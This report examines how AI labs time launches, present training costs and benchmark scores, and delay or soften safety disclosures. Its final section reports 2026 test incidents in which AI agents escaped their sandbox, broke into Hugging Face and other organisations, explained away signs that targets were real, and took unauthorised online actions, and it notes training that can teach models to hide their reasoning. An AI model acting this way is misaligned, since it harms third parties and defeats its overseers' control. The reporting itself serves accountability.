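The best-known possible examples of timed releases are the American launches that followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, and Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. Opus 5 overtook K3 and took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Taboga notes that some commentators suspect US labs of keeping trained models in reserve to release when a competitor catches up. He finds the sequence consistent with that idea but says no public evidence confirms it.

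At the 2026 release rate, including Sonnet and Flash models, any eight-day period had a 46% chance of at least one release and a 13% chance of two or more, so the pair of launches was mildly unusual. The 13% probably overstates how unusual it was, because the eight-day window is just long enough to include Opus 5.

The intervals between Anthropic's own releases further weaken the suspicion that it timed Opus 5 to answer K3. The gaps between Opus models in the table were 73, 70, 42 and 57 days, the last being the gap before Opus 5, and the next model followed 60 days later. If Anthropic brought Opus 5 forward to answer K3, it did so by no more than a week or two. A lab couldn't have trained and tested such a model in eight days, so K3 could only have affected the release date.

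A price cut is much easier to make quickly than a model release. On 30 July, two weeks after K3, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. These are the smaller models in the family, and OpenAI announced no cut for GPT-5.6 Sol, K3's closest competitor. Lower running costs would explain the cuts as well as competition from K3 does.

There is better evidence that a rival mattered in two other launches. On 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's crash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised DeepSeek's R1 and added that "we will pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward (Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025)). OpenAI released o3-mini three days later. But Altman had said in mid-January that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so its date hardly changed. A chief executive whose product has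 just lost its lead also has a reason to promise better ones soon, whether or not the schedule has moved.

The other case is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI launched on 11 December 2025, about a week after declaring a "code red", according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025). The code red was probably a response to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released about two weeks before it. OpenAI must have trained most of GPT-5.2 earlier, but a company-wide emergency can move staff and computing power to finishing a model, so it probably brought the launch forward. This is probably the clearest reaction to a rival in the table, but the seven-day test doesn't detect it because GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

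On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI launched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). A gap of minutes is harder to attribute to chance than a same-day launch, unless both companies habitually launch at the same hour. A lab with a finished model and a written announcement could respond that quickly. It could also have learned the rival's date in advance, since cloud companies and launch customers often work with several labs. Without internal messages, outsiders can't tell whether either lab timed its launch around the other's, or which one did.

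A lab may also try to launch just before a rival. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Sonnet 5.5 the day before GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic could have anticipated both OpenAI launches, because OpenAI (2026) had published a post on 18 August about pacing the development of models with dangerous cyber abilities, and GPT-6.1 Sol launched at DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference. But the timing may have other explanations. Sonnet 5.5 belonged to a family that Anthropic had begun releasing on 22 September, and the first week of September is a natural time to launch after the summer holidays.

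Conferences explain some other release dates as well. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the opening day of its developer conference, Google I/O. A company chooses such a date for effect, since the audience is already watching, but it does so months ahead and can't be responding to a rival's launch the week before. OpenAI therefore probably didn't choose 29 September for GPT-6.1 Sol in response to Opus 5.5, although the two models came out a week apart.

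### Launching near a funding round or filing

In two weeks in 2026, Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 (28 May), raised money from investors (late May), announced its confidential IPO filing (1 June) and launched Fable 5 (9 June). Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that OpenAI filed in the same period and that both companies were publishing warnings about the speed of AI progress. Stan also writes that both had released their most powerful models yet. That fits Anthropic, but OpenAI's changelog shows no new flagship for developers between GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 in July.

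Two details make Anthropic's timing look deliberate. Opus 4.8 came only 42 days after Opus 4.7, the shortest gap between Opus models in the table. It also topped a leading intelligence ranking for only about a week before Fable 5 overtook it, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* (2026). A company with a stronger model almost ready might have skipped the weaker one, unless it wanted to be in the lead while talking to investors.

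The launch post for Fable 5 offers an ordinary reason for releasing Opus 4.8 first. Fable 5 sends questions on some risky topics, such as cybersecurity, to Opus 4.8, so the earlier release meant a strong model was already available to answer them. Anthropic also said when it launched Opus 4.8 that models in the class of Mythos, its most advanced, would follow within weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026). Investors who followed the news therefore already knew that Opus 4.8 wouldn't be Anthropic's best public model for long.

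The coincidence is also less striking because Anthropic launches models often. Counting Sonnet and Haiku, it launched 11 between 1 January and 13 October 2026. Half of the 286 days in that period fell within a week before or after a Claude launch.

It is also unclear what Anthropic would have gained. In a private round, a company can show investors its unreleased models and test results directly, so it doesn't need a public launch to impress them. A confidential filing sells no shares, and Anthropic didn't set a price for its offering until November. If it wanted to raise that price, autumn was the time to launch a model. It did launch Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 then, but quiet-period rules favour companies that keep to their usual pattern of announcements.

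A funding round can influence when a lab launches a model even if nobody chose the date with investors in mind. Investors often want to see a product roadmap, and a lab that has promised a model by the end of May has a reason to deliver it by then. The money from a round may also pay for the computing capacity a launch needs, in which case the two would come close together because the launch depends on the money. Outsiders would need the lab's internal launch plans to tell these explanations apart, especially any plans showing that the launch date changed after the date of a round or filing changed.

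### Announcing a model before people can use it

In staged access, a lab announces what a model can do but at first limits who may use it. The lab can therefore time the announcement and the wider release separately. Between the two dates, investors and rivals know about the capability, but most outsiders can't test it. A lab could use this gap to claim the lead before a rival's launch, or to delay independent tests that might be less flattering. It would also get two rounds of press coverage.

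Investors sometimes react before a product is generally available. JFrog lost nearly a quarter of its value the day Anthropic released Claude Code Security as a limited preview in February 2026. By contrast, anyone could use DeepSeek's R1 a week before prices moved. If investors wait for evidence from outside the lab, limiting access delays the market's reaction.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI published "Path to Astra", a post about the critical capabilities and safeguards of GPT-6 Astra. It launched the model on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days (The Next Web, 2026). On 8 September it published an OpenAI model's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The timing could have ordinary explanations, even though the sequence looks carefully planned. A lab has good reasons to explain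 a model's dangers before launch, and the date of a mathematical result depends on when the proof is ready.

The delays before Astra's launch are harder to explain as publicity. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had put off the release earlier in the year because of the model's cyber abilities. During the delay, OpenAI earned nothing from selling the model, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. OpenAI then gave Astra first to enterprise customers with access to Daybreak, its programme for approved security teams (Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*). Giving defenders the model first makes more sense for a lab worried about attackers than for one only seeking attention, though security teams are also valuable customers.

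OpenAI said it did not want to restrict access to GPT-5.6. It described the limited preview as part of a US government access process that shouldn't "become the long-term default", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the government for a delay that customers disliked, and complaining about the restriction also drew attention to the model's capability. But a company that had chosen the delay for effect would be unlikely to publicly criticize an administration whose approval it still needed.

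In June 2026, Anthropic launched its strongest models, making Fable 5 available to everyone, with safeguards, and restricting Mythos 5 to selected users. It suspended access to both on 12 June, three days after the launch, and restored it on 1 July. For almost three weeks, Fable 5's launch scores were public while customers couldn't use the model. Anthropic is unlikely to have planned this for effect, because it apologised to customers and lost sales just after filing to go public.

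Limited computing capacity is often the most ordinary reason for a staged launch. Moonshot let everyone subscribe to Kimi K3 at once and had to stop taking new subscribers within days. A lab that admits business customers first, then paying subscribers, then everyone else can add computing power as demand grows. Restrictions suggest limited capacity when they last a few days and the most profitable customers get access first. Restrictions tied to dangerous uses, such as the separate approval OpenAI requires for GPT-5.6 Cyber, suggest concern about misuse and usually remain after the lab has enough capacity.

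## How do labs choose which costs and test scores to report?

A lab chooses which numbers to announce as well as when to launch. The reported cost of training a model depends on which work the lab counts. A test score depends on how many tries the model gets, and how good the score looks depends on which competing models the lab shows beside it. So a lab can publish a correct figure that most readers misunderstand. The best-documented example is DeepSeek's training cost, which many investors took as bad news for Nvidia in January 2025.

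### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million covered

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the base model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. DeepSeek counted GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rental price of $2:

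| Stage of the final run | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extra training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which makes the model follow instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The GPU hours DeepSeek reported are believable. It used 2,048 chips and needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens, which comes to about 182,000 GPU hours per trillion and 2.69 million for the whole dataset, within about 1% of the reported figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated the total at about 2.5 million hours, using general formulas that link a model's size to the computing it needs.

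DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably never paid the $2 hourly rent. But the assumed price matters less than it may seem, because any price between $1.50 and $3 an hour gives a total between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

The costs DeepSeek left out of its total matter much more. In the sentence after the total, DeepSeek said it had left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it contributes. The total also leaves out salaries.

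DeepSeek later published a second figure, $294,000, for the work that turned V3 into R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), $202,000 went to training an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning, $10,000 to creating training examples, and $82,000 to training R1 itself. Adding V3's final run brings the total to $5.87 million. The $294,000 also excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on a different type of chip, the A100.

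### What the headlines dropped

In both cases, the public overlooked the costs that DeepSeek had excluded. The headline on a Reuters story at CTV News gave $294,000 as the cost of training R1 and didn't mention the base model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* first called the earlier cited numbers "not yet true", then added a note that this referred to the public's reading of them, because DeepSeek had stated the exclusion itself. DeepSeek did choose to put the small number in its introduction and call it economical, but it stated the exclusion in the next sentence, which a lab trying to mislead readers would be unlikely to do.

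Outside estimates of the wider cost differ greatly because they measure different things. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. Those machines also serve customers and run trading for High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent fund, so the estimate is far too high for V3 alone.

A figure in between comes from the share of research computing spending that goes to final runs. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. If V3's final run took a similar share, the research computing behind it cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is only a rough guide because the shares have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models.

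The relevant cost depends on the question. Repeating DeepSeek's recipe would take about $5.6 million of computing for someone who already knew it, and working it out would take several times as much. An investor forecasting chip sales would care about everything DeepSeek bought.

DeepSeek was efficient even on a like-for-like basis. Taboga cites Stanford AI Index estimates of $79 million in computing for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. But GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. That is a factor of 11 over 21 months, which would cut GPT-4's $79 million to about $7 million. V3 was a better model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably ahead of the trend, though by much less than the headlines implied.

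### Why a lab might want to look cheap or expensive

A low training cost makes a lab's low prices look sustainable. When DeepSeek launched its V4-Pro model in April 2026, it charged $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25, according to Fortune (2026). Customers are more likely to build a product on a low-priced model if they believe the price reflects efficiency. A low cost can also impress researchers the lab wants to hire, and it makes investors in rival labs ask why those labs spend so much more.

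DeepSeek also had a political reason to report using few chips. US officials told Reuters that it had large volumes of H100 chips obtained after export controls began, while Nvidia said it had used lawfully acquired H800s. A small chip count fits Nvidia's account better. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's computing out of its first paper because the number would reveal more chips than were consistent with its story. DeepSeek later published a small figure, 147,000 chip-hours on a cluster of 512 chips. If it is accurate, they were wrong to infer a large number from the omission, although the figure excludes preparatory work.

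A high cost can also help a lab. It suggests that competitors would need as much money to catch up, and it helps the lab justify raising billions from investors. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* quotes Altman as replying "It's more than that" when asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of current models at $100 million and of some still in training at about $1 billion. Neither explained what he had counted. Renting 30,000 chips for 50 days at $3 an hour each would cost $108 million, so Altman may have meant one final run, or he may have included experiments and staff. Many people compared DeepSeek's narrow figure with these undefined ones.

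A high research cost doesn't by itself protect a lab's lead. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can copy the result for a fraction of the cost.

### What labs publish now

DeepSeek has become less forthcoming about cost. V3's abstract gave the GPU hours, but the abstract, introduction and pre-training section of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give the number of tokens and parameters without hours or dollars. DeepSeek may have left out the cost because it now needs money. According to insiders cited in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the company began seeking outside funding in April 2026, partly to train larger models. A very low cost would be awkward to show those investors. The same insiders described trouble adapting to new chips, which might have left DeepSeek without a simple rental price to quote.

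The omission hides less than it seems to. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters the model uses for each one. On that basis, V4-Pro's pre-training needed about three times as much as V3's:

(49 billion × 33 trillion) / (37 billion × 14.8 trillion) ≈ 3

At V3's efficiency and price, that would cost about $16 million. DeepSeek also admitted to instability during training and estimated that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months.

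Other developers of open-weight models choose which parts to publish. Most of these entries come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), and the last comes from *EngGPT2* (2026).

| Model | Computing reported | Cost reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 2.1 million H100 hours | None |
| Apertus-70B | About 6 million H200 hours | None |
| Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 | 2,016 H800 chips, but no hours | None |
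| MiniMax-M1 | About 258,000 H800 hours, reinforcement learning only | $0.53 million |
| EngGPT2 | About 250,000 hours, mostly on A100s | €500,000 |

EngGPT2's developers used DeepSeek's method, multiplying GPU hours by an assumed price of €2 per hour. Readers can't rank these models by cost, because the chips differ and MiniMax counted only one stage of training.

A common standard would help. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on whether they disclose the computing used in the final training run, its duration, the hardware and the provider. According to *What Carries Forward?* (2026), the computing figure should cover every stage of training, which would rule out reporting a number like the $294,000 on its own. Stock market listings give outsiders better information about total spending. Epoch AI could calculate the Chinese labs' percentages only because both had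 disclosed their research computing to list in Hong Kong. But company accounts don't show what each model cost.

### How a lab can raise a score without cheating

A lab can choose to report the tests on which its model does best. Patel and colleagues overstated the case against DeepSeek when they wrote that R1's paper omitted benchmarks R1 didn't lead. The paper's main results show R1 behind OpenAI's o1 on several tests, including SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, on which R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. Patel and colleagues also noted that Google published only three benchmarks for a competing model, which gave outsiders even less information.

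The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of test. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. A lab that asks it 64 times could report:

- the average, which is 60%;
- the majority answer, which would be right about 93% of the time;
- whether any of the 64 answers was right, which is practically certain.

A lab can legitimately report the average score, the majority-vote score or the share of questions with any correct attempt, as long as it labels which one it used. The average is the best guide to what a customer gets from asking a question once. A majority vote over 64 attempts is useful but costs 64 times as much. Counting any correct attempt helps only when the user can recognise the right answer, as with a program that can be tested. For R1, DeepSeek reported averages over as many as 64 attempts per question,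 and a separate majority-vote score for one mathematics test.

Labs also choose how much reasoning effort a model uses in the tests they report. V4's headline results come from V4-Pro-Max, the highest-effort mode. Customers who use a cheaper mode will usually get worse answers.

A score can be too high because the test questions were in the training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten tokens (words or parts of words) with a test question or answer, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that paraphrased questions could still have remained.

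Finally, a lab chooses which models to compare. Fortune reported on 24 April 2026 that DeepSeek had compared V4 with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. DeepSeek couldn't have tested GPT-5.5 in a day, so the comparison was probably just out of date. Rivals' models can also be hard to access. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 is difficult to use from mainland China, and the two companies may not have run the tests in the same way.

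### The Leaderboard Illusion

Independent leaderboards should prevent much of this, because someone other than the lab runs the test. On Chatbot Arena, now simply called Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by d points should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

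so a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena contests held between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that developers could enter several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten. Singh and several of the other researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks.

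Testing many versions of a model raises the best score even if they are all equally good. Among 27 random draws from a bell curve, the largest is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. To measure the luck in an Arena score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, or roughly two standard deviations. The best of 27 identical models would therefore score about 21 points above its true level on average, and its published margin of error would not reflect this.

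Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary elsewhere in their paper gives about 100 points from ten. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread between versions that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It put the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. It also said that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could use it.

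Arena is right about the simulation. Picking the best of 20 versions would gain 50 points only if the versions' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the 10 or 11 that luck accounts for. By this arithmetic, about 42 of the 50 points would reflect voters' real preference for the winning version, and the other 8 would be luck.

A version that voters prefer isn't necessarily a better model. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters, not the one people could download. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Arena dismisses the different scores of identical copies as ordinary noise, but this supports Singh and colleagues, because labs can exploit noise by picking the best of many scores. Willison, a software developer, complained that Arena's first response avoided the main issue,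 that labs could discard their bad scores.

Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests. In their experiment, training a model on such data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a similar gain with human voters.

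In May 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, until 2,000 new votes came in. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the public ranking. Under Arena's policy of April 2026, the score of any model that had been in anonymous testing stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for most of the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring version. But labs can still test many versions and keep the results private, and Arena didn't adopt the researchers' proposals to publish every score and cap the number of versions.

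Arena also has a commercial interest in keeping labs happy. By June 2026 it was selling evaluations to labs and other businesses at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). There is no evidence that payment changes a ranking.

### Checking a launch from outside

Independent tests of Kimi K3 supported one of Moonshot's claims and weakened another. Moonshot presented K3 as a frontier model in July 2026, and Artificial Analysis broadly agreed. It gave K3 57 points on its index, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of long office projects, K3 came second to Fable 5.

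The price was more misleading, because K3 used so many tokens that it lost much of its discount against Sol. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared, at 33 tokens a second to Sol's 69. Moonshot's price per token was accurate, but a customer could have discovered the heavy token use only by running the model or reading someone else's test.

### Models that outsiders can't use

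Outsiders can't independently test a model that a lab keeps to itself. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The following month, Patel and colleagues described o3 as significantly more capable than R1, at a time when most people couldn't use o3. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, FrontierMath's operator measured a score of about 10%. Both scores could be right, because OpenAI had used more computing power in its test, the released model was a different version, and the set of problems had changed. But for four months, investors and rivals had a score that didn't describe the model OpenAI eventually released.

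A lab can also announce something that an unreleased model produced. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 was a proof, which mathematicians can check without access to the model. But they can't check how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much computing it used, or how much people helped. A model that solves one of the two problems it tries is far more impressive than one that solves one in 200, yet the published proof could be the same. Investors trying to predict what the model will do for customers need to know the number of failures as much as the success.

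Labs have good reasons to announce some results before releasing the model. The model may be too dangerous or too expensive to release, and mathematicians want to see a proof as soon as it exists. Arena's 2026 policy offers a partial remedy for scores. Arena ranks an unreleased model only if the lab publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the public will get the same model. If the lab releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it has tested the new version.

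## Do financial interests delay or soften safety results?

Labs usually publish a model's test scores on launch day, because good scores attract customers. Safety results sometimes come weeks later, and labs have launched some models without publishing any. A worrying result can put off customers and investors, so a lab has a financial reason to delay it or word it gently. Overworked staff and cautious lawyers can also delay or soften results, and readers can rarely tell from a late document why it was late.

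### Late and missing system cards

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and several other companies promised the White House they would report on the abilities, limits and risks of each significant new model. xAI made a looser promise at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI all launched important models without a system card.

| Model | Launch | Safety document | Company's explanation |
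|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April, about three weeks later | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August, six weeks later | None at launch, though an adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google had test scores ready when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, and within days it offered the model free to everyone who used its Gemini app. OpenAI had a better argument for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, because the model was weaker than o3, which came out two days later with a full one. But a weaker model can have its own faults. Researchers who trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code found that it then gave harmful answers more often than the older GPT-4o did after the same training.

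Google and OpenAI each used to decide which releases needed a report. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest labs to produce a safety report no later than launch, which removes much of that discretion. Criticism of 2026 releases has therefore tended to concern what the documents contain and whether labs follow them. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the two disagreed about how to interpret the framework's wording.

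### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for serious risks. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months in. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

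Both accounts could be true. Automated tests get through far more questions in a day than people can, but people still need as much time to think of dangers that nobody has tested for. Hurried testing also finds less, so a lab can publish everything it found and still make its model look safer than slower testing would have.

### Transparency scores

The most systematic measure of what labs publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other institutions have compiled since 2023. They score each company on its disclosure of 100 pieces of information about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own reports for the latest edition, in December 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*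 (2025). The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall occurred because the researchers added new questions and scored several companies for the first time. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each, and the other ten companies averaged about 40. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or any steps to reduce them.

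The researchers explain companies' openness in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Their paper suggests that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly open, since the five in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. In Stanford HAI's summary, the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to care about transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. The 81-point gap in scores does suggest that companies have a lot of choice, but customers may influence that choice. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation before they buy, which would give those companies a financial interest in disclosure.

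The Index covers training data, energy use and many other topics besides safety, so a low score doesn't mean that a company hid a safety result. The models it scored, such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, came out before California's law took effect, so the scores can't show whether the law has helped.

### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests.

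The dates below come mainly from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest related activity | May | April |
| Lab finds out | 20 July, a day after an alert | 23–24 July |
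| Lab tells those affected | 20 July | 27 July, though it had yet to reach one of the three |
| First public report | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July by Anthropic |
| Lab's fuller account | 26 August | 31 August |
| Independent review | 26 August | Still planned on 31 August |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, without knowing whose agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By OpenAI's own dates, it told Hugging Face on the day it worked out that its agents were responsible, and told the public a day later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* could suggest that OpenAI withheld the news, but it counts from the intrusion on 11 July, and by OpenAI's account it had not noticed its agents' role for nine of those days.

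OpenAI had a strong commercial reason not to notice the attack on Hugging Face. It launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Fortune (2026) reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers the same day. One version of that model took part in the attack. OpenAI says it didn't know at the time, though it admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Nothing public contradicts this, but outsiders have not fully checked it. OpenAI asked the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that ends six days before the first alert. Their 91-page analysis is much better evidence of what the agents did than of when the staff knew.

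The details came out slowly. By 24 July neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and other industry executives were demanding more information, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. On 5 August OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had also exploited a weakness in the company's own testing infrastructure, weeks before they reached Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's 37-page report followed three weeks later. It omitted the researchers' instructions to the agents and, unlike Hugging Face's account, contained no code. But OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent.

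OpenAI's quick admission is weak evidence of how it handles bad news in general, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had strong reason to look for the culprit. In Dye's model, companies hide less when outsiders are more likely to know that news exists.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic's case comes closer to a test of candour. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could have told them privately and published nothing. It published six days after identifying the incidents and described the worst one, in which an older model continued after recognising that its target was real.

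The timing of the publication was still convenient for Anthropic in one respect, because it launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, the day it identified all three incidents, and customers who read the launch announcement didn't know about them. Anthropic had ordinary reasons to wait. It hadn't yet warned the organisations its models had broken into, and the incidents involved other models, which were running without the safeguards that customers get. But nothing public shows whether anyone considered delaying the launch or mentioning the incidents alongside it.

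Anthropic's description of the cause also changed. On 30 July it thought the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It also listed several differences from OpenAI's incidents, all favourable to Anthropic. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both a security failure and two alignment problems. The models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic noted that it had described both tendencies in earlier system cards.

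The first account was therefore softer than the second, and it was the one that made headlines. But Anthropic wrote it after a week's work, promised to update it, and included most of the awkward facts that later supported the harsher conclusion. Anthropic could have stopped there to protect its reputation, but in its August post it admitted that it had accidentally trained some models on their own private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

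Neither lab needed to conceal anything during the weeks before it found out. Anthropic explained that it had generally run automated checks on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Six of the 141,006 test runs it later reviewed led to break-ins. If it had checked a random 10% of them, the chance of missing all six would have been

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

When it finally searched the whole set, it found them in about a day. A lab can therefore stay ignorant of bad news by spending less on looking for it. Because this saves money and needs no intention to deceive, it may be a more important effect of financial pressure than editing what labs publish.

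On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Unlike the labs, the Institute has no customers or shareholders who might react to such news.

### Did any price move?

None of the three companies had listed shares in July, so there was no direct share price to measure. Futures linked to OpenAI fell around the release of Kimi K3 in mid-July, but the public didn't learn of OpenAI's role in the attack until the 21st, so that news can't have caused the fall. Microsoft and Amazon own parts of the labs, so their share prices could be an indirect measure, but OpenAI and Anthropic both made their disclosures during earnings season, and Anthropic's came on the day OpenAI cut its prices. These effects would be hard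 to separate in an event study.

Later fundraising gives a rough idea of how much investors minded the disclosures. In November investors paid more than Anthropic's proposed price range for its shares, although its prospectus described such incidents. OpenAI raised money at a lower valuation than it had first sought, but Reuters linked this to a general cooling towards AI companies. So there is no public evidence that either disclosure did a lab much harm with investors, though a fall of a few percent in a private company's value would not be publicly visible.

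### What California requires

Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later training. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a developer must publish a short transparency report before or when it deploys such a model or a substantially modified version. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law has no exception for "experimental" releases, and a company can't exempt a model by declaring it isn't at the frontier.

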